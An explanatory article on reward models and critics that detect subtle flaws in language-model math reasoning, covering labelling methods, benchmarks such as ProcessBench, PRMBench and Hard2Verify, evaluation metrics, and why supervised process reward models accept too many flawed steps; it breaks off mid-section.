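# Reward models and specialised discriminators for detecting subtly flawed reasoning

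## What is a reward model for reasoning, and what is a subtle flaw?

A reward model scores the output of a language model, called the policy. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or as the reward in further training. In reasoning tasks, the output is a chain of written steps, and the score should drop when one of them is wrong. A wrong step is hardest to detect when it reads well and appears among correct ones.

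Four lines of school algebra are enough to introduce the parts. The problem is to find all real solutions of $x^2 - 3x = 2x - 6$, and a language model writes:

1. Factor both sides: $x(x-3) = 2(x-3)$.
2. Divide both sides by $x-3$: $x = 2$.
3. Check: at $x = 2$ both sides equal $-2$.
4. So the only solution is $x = 2$.

The factoring and the arithmetic of the check are correct. The division is wrong because $x-3$ may be zero, in which case the equation holds. Dividing therefore loses a second solution, $x = 3$. Nothing in the four lines looks odd, and the successful check makes the answer seem more reliable than it is.

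### What each kind of model outputs

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score, usually the estimated probability that it is correct: 0.2, say. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early one by sampling 100 solutions to each problem and labelling each by its final answer alone. Here the answer key lists 2 and 3, the solution offers only 2, and the label is "incorrect". A score of 0.2 would be a good result, though it would not show where the trouble is. A score of 0.9 would be a false positive, meaning that the model accepts something flawed. (A false negative is the reverse, the rejection of something sound.)

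A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. A good one might give the four lines scores of 0.98, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, with the drop at the division. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had their PRM predict one label token after the last token of each step, so a single pass over the solution yields all the scores. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a separate prompt for each step, containing the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and the PRM outputs one of two label words.

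Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number, commonly their product or their minimum. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are taken at face value. Suppose the PRM misses the flaw in the solution and scores its steps 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. The product is about 0.75 and the minimum is 0.90. Every step scored below 1 lowers the product, even if the step is correct, whereas the minimum falls only when a step scores lower than all the earlier ones.

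A generative verifier, or critic, writes an analysis before its verdict. For this solution it might write that the second line divides by $x-3$, which is zero at $x=3$, so the derivation loses a solution and the answer is incorrect. A reader can check that objection, but can't check a bare score such as 0.07. However, a critic can also write a fluent but wrong defence of the division. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, note that such a verifier can still supply a number, the probability it assigns to the words of its verdict. "Discriminator" here means any model trained to separate sound from flawed reasoning, whether it outputs a score or a critique.

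In reinforcement learning, it matters a good deal where the score is assigned, because the policy produces its text one token at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, while a process reward is given at the end of each step. An outcome reward would give the four lines a single low score, while a process reward would lower the score at the division.

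### The loss, and where labels come from

Developers commonly train these models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they show the model examples with the desired label or text and adjust its weights so that it reproduces them. For a PRM the quantity to minimise is usually the cross-entropy, summed over the $K$ steps of a solution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

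Here $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and $r_i$ is the model's score for it. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints the same sum without the minus sign, but the sign is needed if training is to minimise the loss. If the four lines are labelled 1, 0, 0, 0, the good scores above give a loss of about 0.18 in natural logarithms, and the fooled scores give about 7.6. An ORM's loss is the same expression with one term for the whole solution. A generative verifier's loss is the cross-entropy over the tokens of an example critique.

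The formula has no term for *why* a step is wrong. A PRM has to learn about errors such as dividing by zero from the pattern of labels, so what it learns depends heavily on who or what supplied them.

People are the obvious source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset holds about 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset well above grade-school level. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but misleading step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

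PRM800K is relevant to subtle errors because of how its solutions were chosen. In the main phase of collection, labellers mostly saw "convincing" wrong answers, which the best PRM at that point rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Much of the resulting dataset therefore resembles the four lines above, with 73.1% of all steps correct but only 14.2% of solutions ending in a correct answer.

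Human labels are expensive, and annotators disagree. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) dropped about 20% of their annotations because agreement between annotators was low or the problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions.

Shao and colleagues replaced the annotators with sampling. In their method, a second model writes eight continuations from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The resulting Monte Carlo label can be soft, which is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, or hard, which is 1 if any of them does. If seven continuations from the division stop at $x=2$ and one goes back to the original equation and recovers $x=3$, the soft label is 1/8, but the hard label is 1, so the division counts as a good step. Shao and colleagues trained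 on hard labels for convenience and acknowledge that their definition of a good step introduces some noise.

A stronger model can also do the labelling. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones because running the same comparisons with people would have cost too much. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model verify each step several times independently and aggregates the judgements, with no human labels or answer key. The reliability of such labels probably depends on the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), where the tasks involve document search rather than mathematics, labels from the model QwQ-32B agreed with the research team's on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 solutions. In a second audit, a frontier model replaced the human checkers, and its chance-corrected agreement with QwQ-32B was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The paper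 attributes the low figure to a subjective criterion, whether a passage of reasoning adds useful new information. That explanation is fair, and it also suggests why so much of this research stays in mathematics, where "correct" is better defined.

### Wrong steps and wrong prefixes

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. The division is erroneous by this definition. The check is harder to classify because its arithmetic is true, but it belongs to a derivation that has already lost a solution. Jia and colleagues argue that later steps inherit an earlier error, which makes the correctness of each later step on its own ill-defined. They therefore label prefixes, each consisting of the question and the first $t$ steps.

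Write $c_t = 1$ if the first $t$ steps contain no error and $c_t = 0$ if they do. Adding a line cannot remove an error from the lines above it, so

$$c_{t+1} \le c_t .$$

(Jia and colleagues use 1 for an error, so their inequality is reversed. Here, "positive" always means "judged correct".) The labels of any solution are therefore a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, and either run may be empty. A solution with $K$ steps has only $K+1$ possible labellings, not $2^K$, and the position of the first error, if there is one, determines every label. First-error identification is the task of naming that position or stating that there is no error.

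The argument assumes that the model never retracts an earlier step. After its check, a model might write that $x-3$ could be zero after all and that $x=3$ also works. Jia and colleagues exclude such self-correction from their main analysis and treat it separately. Under the labelling rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can be labelled good.

Labelling practice varies for the steps after an error, even when the solution doesn't correct itself. Uesato and colleagues mark everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the check in the example would have no label. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* judges the current step by whether it is valid given its prefix, so the check might well pass. Two PRMs can therefore give the same line very different scores without either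 being at fault, and comparisons between them need some care.

Monte Carlo labels depart further from this definition, since Shao and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues use an intermediate definition, in which a step is a "major mistake" if it states something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

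### Kinds of subtle flaw

The simplest kind of subtle flaw is a local slip, such as a lost minus sign or a miscopied coefficient. It is subtle because of its position, and anyone who looks at the right line can confirm it. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where a reader is likely to miss it.

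An unjustified inference is different because the statement may be true. The last line of the example moves from "2 is a solution" to "2 is the only solution", but the check supports only the first claim. Even if the equation had only one solution, making the last line true, that line would not follow from the check.

Another subtle flaw is applying a theorem without establishing its conditions. A common factor can be cancelled only if it is not zero, and the division in the example skips that check. Scientific American reports the same fault at research level, where a model cites a result from the literature as though it were stronger than it is. A discriminator cannot catch this flaw just by comparing the lines with one another, because detecting it requires knowledge of the theorem's conditions and a check that the argument establishes them.

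A proof with a missing case, such as one that covers positive and negative numbers but forgets zero, may contain no false line until it claims to have covered everything. The kinds of flaw overlap, because in the example the missing condition causes the missing case.

The last kind, called a flawed positive, is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the question is changed to "find the smallest real solution" and the same derivation ends with 2, the answer is correct but the division is as bad as before. The solution matches the answer key, and it also passes under Monte Carlo labelling because continuations from the division will tend to arrive at 2.

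A hard negative is a wrong step that is difficult to tell from a right one, and any of these flaws can produce one.

### From grade-school problems to research manuscripts

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and found that using a verifier to choose among sampled solutions raised accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Their training data labelled solutions with flawed reasoning as correct if the final answer was right, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. A year later Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Final-answer error rates were nearly equal, at 14.8% when an ORM chose the solution and 14.1% when a PRM did. But when they trained the policy directly on final-answer correctness,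 at least 12.4% of its right answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems, with far more labels and a PRM built on GPT-4. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly beating both an ORM and majority voting. Within months, *Math-Shepherd* introduced a PRM trained without human step labels. Training Mistral-7B, a small open model, with this PRM raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

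All of that work used problems with known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, selected from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that by late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

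The warning came true a day later. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a local slip, the most minor flaw on the list above. A sign error had invalidated the argument of one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part that has no Lean proof.

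Human readers cannot check so many manuscripts quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his specialty and found seven that he thought relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In February, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, was hard to establish without expert review.

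The labels that are easiest to obtain are also unavailable for manuscripts like these. Both the outcome labels of Cobbe and colleagues and the Monte Carlo labels of Shao and colleagues require a final answer to compare with a key, and a proof usually has none. Lightman and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, writing that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is equivalent to finding its first mistake.

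## How is the ability to find subtle flaws measured?

Researchers test discriminators on three tasks. In the step-level task, the discriminator judges every step. In first-error identification, it finds the first wrong step, and in the solution-level task, it accepts or rejects the whole solution. All three tasks use solutions whose flaws have already been located.

The same model can score very differently on these tasks. The four-line solution that divides by $x-3$ is an example, if every step from the division onwards counts as wrong. A discriminator that rejects the division and the last line but passes the check, whose arithmetic is fine, judges three of the four steps correctly. It also identifies the first error and correctly rejects the solution. A discriminator that rejects only the factoring, which is sound, misjudges all four steps and names the wrong first error. But it also rejects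 the solution, so the two models tie on the solution-level task.

### Accuracy on sound items and on flawed ones

Plain accuracy is a poor measure because it depends on the share of items that are flawed. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad problems, of which 1,080 (58%) are correct. A verifier that accepts every step is therefore right 58% of the time without finding any errors.

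The usual remedy is to compute accuracy separately on the correct items, $a_c$, and on the flawed ones, $a_f$, and then to combine the two as a mean (balanced accuracy) or as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_c + a_f}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{2\,a_c\,a_f}{a_c + a_f}$$

The verifier that accepts everything has $a_c = 100\%$ and $a_f = 0$, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its harmonic mean $H$ is 0. A verifier that flips a coin at every step gets 50% on both measures. Balanced accuracy is therefore the same for both verifiers. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so it is low for a verifier that does well on only one of them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, call $H$ the "F1 score", which is confusing because F1 normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues call it "balanced F1".

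In first-error identification, each item is a whole solution. Here $a_c$ is the share of sound solutions for which the discriminator reports no error, and $a_f$ is the share of flawed ones for which it names exactly the right step. An answer that is one step late gets no credit. Guessing also scores much lower on this task, because the Hard2Verify solutions average just over nine steps and a random choice among the ten or so possible answers would be right about 10% of the time. Pandit and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline here too, which makes some of the first-error scores look worse than they are.

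### Errors that models made and errors that researchers planted

ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, uses errors that models made on their own. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level datasets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. One of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then re-split all the solutions into steps of comparable size. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution for comparison. Three experts first read each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total, which left 3,400.

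Discarding solutions on which five mathematicians disagree makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because an error they disagree about may well be subtle. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from the hardest problems. Even among the solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the sound GSM8K ones.

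ProcessBench is also dated. Its errors come from 2024 models, and OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 when the benchmark was released. The best PRM tested at release, which the Qwen team had fine-tuned on PRM800K, scored 56.5, and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5. ProcessBench scores don't show which kinds of flaw a model misses, because Zheng and colleagues judged it intractable to sort the errors by type and did not ask annotators to do it.

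Planting the errors avoids this problem, because whoever plants a flaw knows what kind it is and where. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories. The category closest to the division by $x-3$ covers missing conditions and prerequisites. The fourteen open PRMs averaged 54.4 on this category and 61.5 on plain false statements, on a scale where random guessing gives 50. The best score of any model on missing conditions was 63.3, and people scored 81.6. This is some of the most direct evidence that a missing condition is harder to detect than a false statement, at least for PRMs of early 2025 and flaws written by GPT-4o.

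The overall PRMBench score needs more caution. Two of the nine categories test for redundant or circular steps, which Song and colleagues treat as inefficiency, and a third contains only correct alternative solutions. The score is also a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. The weights were chosen to spread the models apart, so the score is better for ranking models than for estimating how many errors a model will miss. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and approved just over 92% of the edits, which suggests that several hundred cases in the full set may have faulty labels.

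It is less clear whether planted flaws resemble the ones that models produce. A sound solution to the school equation would move everything to one side and factor it into $(x-2)(x-3)=0$, giving both answers. Suppose an editing model swaps in the division by $x-3$ but leaves the last line, "$x=2$ or $x=3$", as it was. The last line no longer follows from the one before, and a discriminator can catch the mismatch without understanding division by zero. A policy that makes the mistake itself continues consistently to $x=2$, so there is no mismatch to catch. Pandit and colleagues make this objection to PRMBench in general terms, and add that its human-written text may differ from model output in style and substance. Planted flaws could also be harder to detect than natural ones. One PRMBench category consists of statements that GPT-4o altered while keeping them plausible, and a policy's ordinary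 mistakes may well be less disguised.

Natural errors are also biased, because they reflect the model that made them. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues compared three verifiers in detail. All three were best at catching Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes, and the two stronger verifiers did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A benchmark built from a weak policy's errors may therefore overstate how well a discriminator will catch a strong policy's errors.

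ProcessBench and PRMBench use fairly tidy solutions, averaging about 7 and 13 steps respectively. Reasoning models write much longer drafts, so *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of long chains of thought from models similar to OpenAI's o1, in which people marked the errors. The paper uses it to test PRMs and critics. It acknowledges that annotation is costly, that annotators may be subjective, and that a fixed dataset becomes outdated. Marking only the first error also suits long drafts less well. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that current reasoning models can detect and revise their earlier mistakes, so the first error in a draft may no longer matter by the end.

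### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce published Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test verifiers on proofs by the strongest models of that time. They collected 80 problems from recent competitions, 45 of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad or its shortlists and the rest from contests such as the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem without tools. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions. Open-ended problems, for which a verifier can't rely on a memorised answer, account for 78.5% of these, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

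Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review, and the work took more than 500 hours in total. The first reading alone took an average of 90 minutes per solution. The annotators graded strictly, marking a step wrong if it misused a theorem, left a claim without adequate support or depended on an earlier wrong step. If a proof omitted a case, they marked its last step wrong, since no particular line contains the omission. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are sound, including only 4 of the 72 by Claude Sonnet 4.

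The team then ran 29 verifiers: 23 general language models prompted to act as critics and 6 PRMs. The table gives selected results in percent. The last two columns are harmonic means.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Step level | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
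| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |

Nearly all the difference between strong and weak critics is in how well they detect wrong steps. Weak critics accept almost every step, so they score very well on correct steps but miss most of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B scored a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it found the right first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Song and colleagues had seen the same tendency with planted errors: ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones.

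Pandit and colleagues give two examples of steps with errors in reasoning, rather than calculation, that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and ignored one of them.

PRMs make both kinds of error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B also misses most wrong steps, but it raises enough false alarms that it accepted only 56% of the sound solutions, since rejecting one step means rejecting the whole solution. Its first-error score fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best of any PRM at the time, to 37.3 on this benchmark. It is unclear how much of that fall is due to subtle errors, because the problems are also harder, the solutions come from stronger models, most of them are proofs, and the grading is stricter. The sample is also small. The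 percentages printed for this PRM fit a set of 100 solutions with 18 sound ones, not the full 200. If so, the 56% is 10 out of 18, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 34% to 75%.

The gap between PRMs and the best reasoning models is too wide to be sampling error. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on first errors and the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6, while no PRM scored above 37.3. Model size explains some of the gap, since Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, scored 34.3, close to the 32.5 scored by the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen PRM. More reasoning helped the larger critics. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6. For gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements gave no meaningful gain.

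Even GPT-5 often rejects a flawed proof without locating the flaw. Based on its step verdicts, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked as wrong matched the actual error in only about 107. The first figure may be enough for someone who wants to filter out bad proofs, but the second is needed to judge whether the model can help repair proofs or reward the steps before the error.

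Pandit and colleagues had each of the three policies verify its own solutions and found that the share of steps it judged correctly was almost always higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are correct, so its two shares would be equal. To score higher at verifying than at solving, a policy needs only slightly more correct rejections than false ones.

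These scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since appeared. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026) tests GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, including with a method that rewrites each proof as separate modules, verifies them one by one and maps the results back to the original steps. Its results are not directly comparable with the table because it reports precision and recall for detecting flawed steps. Recall here is the same as $a_f$, but precision, the share of rejected steps that really are wrong, also depends on how common errors are. GPT-5's rates in the table correspond to a precision of about 91%. If only 5% of the steps were wrong, which is plausible for a careful manuscript, the same rates would give a precision of 42%, so most rejected steps would be correct.

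### Thresholds, prompts and grading rules

A PRM outputs a score for each step, so measuring its accuracy requires a threshold below which a step counts as rejected. The PRM that missed the division by $x-3$ scored the four lines 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts every line and fails the first-error task. With a threshold of 0.92, the division is the first line rejected, which is the correct answer. However, the higher threshold also rejects sound steps elsewhere that score 0.91.

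Thresholds don't necessarily carry over from easy problems to hard ones. For the two PRMs by the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. A poorly placed threshold may explain part of that drop but can't explain all of it, because PRMs that needed no such tuning also declined. Pandit and colleagues tuned their thresholds on 100 solutions from Hard2Verify itself, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9, and report that the choice could change the results considerably. The PRMs still scored lower than the critics, which didn't have the advantage of this tuning.

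Critics have no threshold to tune, but their scores depend on the prompt. Pandit and colleagues tested two ways of finding the first error. They either asked the critic for its position directly or asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejection. With the second method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Shifts this large can reorder much of the table, so a difference of a few points between two critics means little unless it holds under both prompts.

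Hard2Verify marks a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even if the step is otherwise valid. The critics were told this rule in their prompt, but a PRM can't be given such an instruction. A PRM trained to judge each step by its own validity would lose marks on all of these steps, so the first-error scores are a fairer comparison between PRMs and critics.

Annotators add a different kind of uncertainty. People scored only 83.8 on PRMBench, so a model in the low 80s would already match them, and any further gains would be hard to interpret. ProcessBench discards solutions that annotators disagree about. Pandit and colleagues instead resolved disagreements through review, which keeps difficult cases in the benchmark but makes the labels depend more on the reviewers' judgement of how much justification a step needs.

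### When benchmark scores and Best-of-N disagree

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers usually judged a PRM by Best-of-N, which samples N solutions, keeps the one the PRM scores highest and counts how often its final answer is right. Song and colleagues ranked seven PRMs on PRMBench, which tests error-finding, and on Best-of-8, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.05). The Math-Shepherd PRM came last on PRMBench, below random guessing, but in Best-of-8 it picked right answers slightly more often (74.3%) than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.4%), which came first on PRMBench.

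Part of the explanation is that Best-of-N gives full credit to a solution with flawed reasoning if its final answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues found reasoning errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer, and in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH ones. A PRM should reject such a solution, but Best-of-N doesn't reward it for doing so and may penalise it if the solution it picks instead has a wrong answer.

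Selection is also easier, since the scores only need to put solutions to the same problem in the right order. Suppose the lowest step score is 0.96 in a sound solution and 0.90 in a flawed one. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM accepts both, which counts as a miss on an error-finding benchmark. But best-of-2 selection under the minimum rule still picks the sound solution.

Best-of-N also distinguishes poorly between reward models. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), ten PRMs choosing among eight answers from the same policy all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. The ten included the paper's own PRM, which was trained with neither step labels nor known answers. It reached 60.1%, against 60.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, even though its ProcessBench scores were modest, from 58.3 on GSM8K down to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that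 a reward model's direct accuracy is an "incomplete proxy" for its usefulness. That is reasonable, but scores this close together would show little correlation with anything, so the result is as much evidence about Best-of-8 as about error-finding.

An ablation by Gan and colleagues is more informative because it changes the training data while keeping the PRM's design fixed. Their full model learned from both step labels and final-answer labels. When they removed the step labels, its average Best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Final-answer labels were evidently enough for learning which solutions tend to reach a correct answer, but much less adequate for learning where a solution goes wrong. Only the second ability is useful for proofs without a final answer.

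## Why do supervised reward models miss subtle errors?

PRMs trained on labelled steps usually accept too many flawed steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the error rates of five models on PRMBench, the benchmark of planted flaws. The table gives each model's two error rates in percent, with their mean in the last column.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
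|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 63.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 58.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 63.1 |

Plain accuracy would hide most of this. On data like PRM800K, where 73.1% of steps are correct, the unrounded rates of the Qwen PRM (95.36% and 30.66%) would give an accuracy of

$$0.731 \times 95.36\% + 0.269 \times 30.66\% \approx 78\%,$$

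while 69% of the errors pass. Accepting every step would already give 73.1%.

GenPRM-7B rejects almost half of the correct steps, so the bias toward accepting steps is common but not universal. Its balanced accuracy is nearly the same as the Qwen PRM's, which suggests that the two models distinguish sound from flawed steps about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they accept a step. GenPRM and ThinkPRM both write out an analysis before the verdict, yet they err in opposite directions.

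A PRM can therefore miss an error because it gives sound and flawed steps similar scores, or because it scores doubtful steps as correct. Changing the threshold can fix the second problem, but it can't separate steps that have the same score.

The 69% also depends on the benchmark. The Qwen PRM's PRMBench scores were 49.1 for redundant steps (which are inefficient rather than wrong), 57.7 for missing conditions and between 66.3 and 78.5 for the four categories of unsound steps. It did much better on the natural errors in ProcessBench. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who trained the model, report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that it named the exact first error in 72.0% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 55.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

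### Most training steps are correct

Most steps in PRM800K are correct even though most of its solutions are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues point out that one error makes a whole solution wrong, while the steps before it may all be sound. Labelling in PRM800K also stops at the first error, which adds to the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues likewise deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong. With this kind of labelling, a ten-line solution whose first error is in line eight contributes seven correct steps and one wrong one.

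Cross-entropy turns this imbalance into leniency. The loss is lowest when the score $r$ of a step equals the share of correct steps among all those that look the same to the model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{0.731}{0.269}.$$

The last factor is about 2.7, so a step whose appearance gives no evidence either way scores 0.731 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that cancelling a common factor without mentioning zero is twice as frequent among wrong steps as among correct ones. The odds then fall to about 1.36 and the score to 0.58, so the PRM still accepts the division by $x-3$. It would reject the division only if such steps were at least 2.7 times as frequent among wrong steps. Glaring errors easily reach that ratio, but subtle ones look much like correct steps.

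These scores are the right probabilities for the training data. Raising the threshold to 0.731 would remove the leniency, but it would not help the PRM distinguish a valid cancellation from an invalid one.

The evidence that imbalance is the main cause is weaker than the argument for it. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen PRM on their own 1.5 million samples rather than on PRM800K, so PRM800K's proportions cannot directly explain the model's bias. Agrawal and colleagues trained that PRM further with cross-entropy on matched pairs of one correct and one wrong step. This balanced training reduced the share of wrong steps it accepted only from 69.34% to 67.26%. Further training may not fully undo a bias learned earlier, but the drop would probably have been larger if imbalance explained most of the bias.

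### A loss that fits each step separately

Agrawal and colleagues also blame the form of the loss. Cross-entropy compares each score with its own label and never compares two possible next steps. After factoring the school equation, a policy could divide by $x-3$, or it could move everything to one side and write $(x-3)(x-2)=0$. Let $s^-$ be the score of the division and $s^+$ the score of the sound alternative. Cross-entropy on the pair is

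$$-\log s^+ - \log(1-s^-),$$

while a pairwise loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

The team trained the Qwen PRM on the same pairs with each loss. The model accepted 67.26% of wrong steps after cross-entropy training and 61.75% after pairwise training. Only the loss differed, so this is fairly good evidence that fitting steps separately contributes to the problem. Still, the 5.5-point difference is small compared with the 69% at the start.

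The paper's explanation of the effect is less convincing. In its main example, a correct step scores 0.85 and a similar wrong one 0.80. Agrawal and colleagues object that cross-entropy penalises the 0.80 heavily even though the ranking is already right. The penalty is unnecessary for choosing between the two steps, but it is needed for detecting errors, because both steps pass a threshold of 0.5.

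They also give a proof that pairwise training accepts fewer wrong steps at any given acceptance rate for correct ones. But the proof assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same amount, which is most of what has to be proved. In a similar run with 12,000 pairs, the pairwise PRM rejected 7.1% of correct steps, compared with 4.3% for the original, so part of its improvement on wrong steps probably comes from rejecting more steps overall.

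### Labels that credit a later recovery

Training on Monte Carlo labels can directly cause a PRM to accept errors. These labels measure a step's chance of leading to the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on them becomes partly a value model, which predicts eventual success instead of judging the current step.

Under the usual hard rule, one success in eight continuations is enough. If the policy recovers from a wrong step with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that the step gets the label "correct" is

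$$1-(1-q)^8.$$

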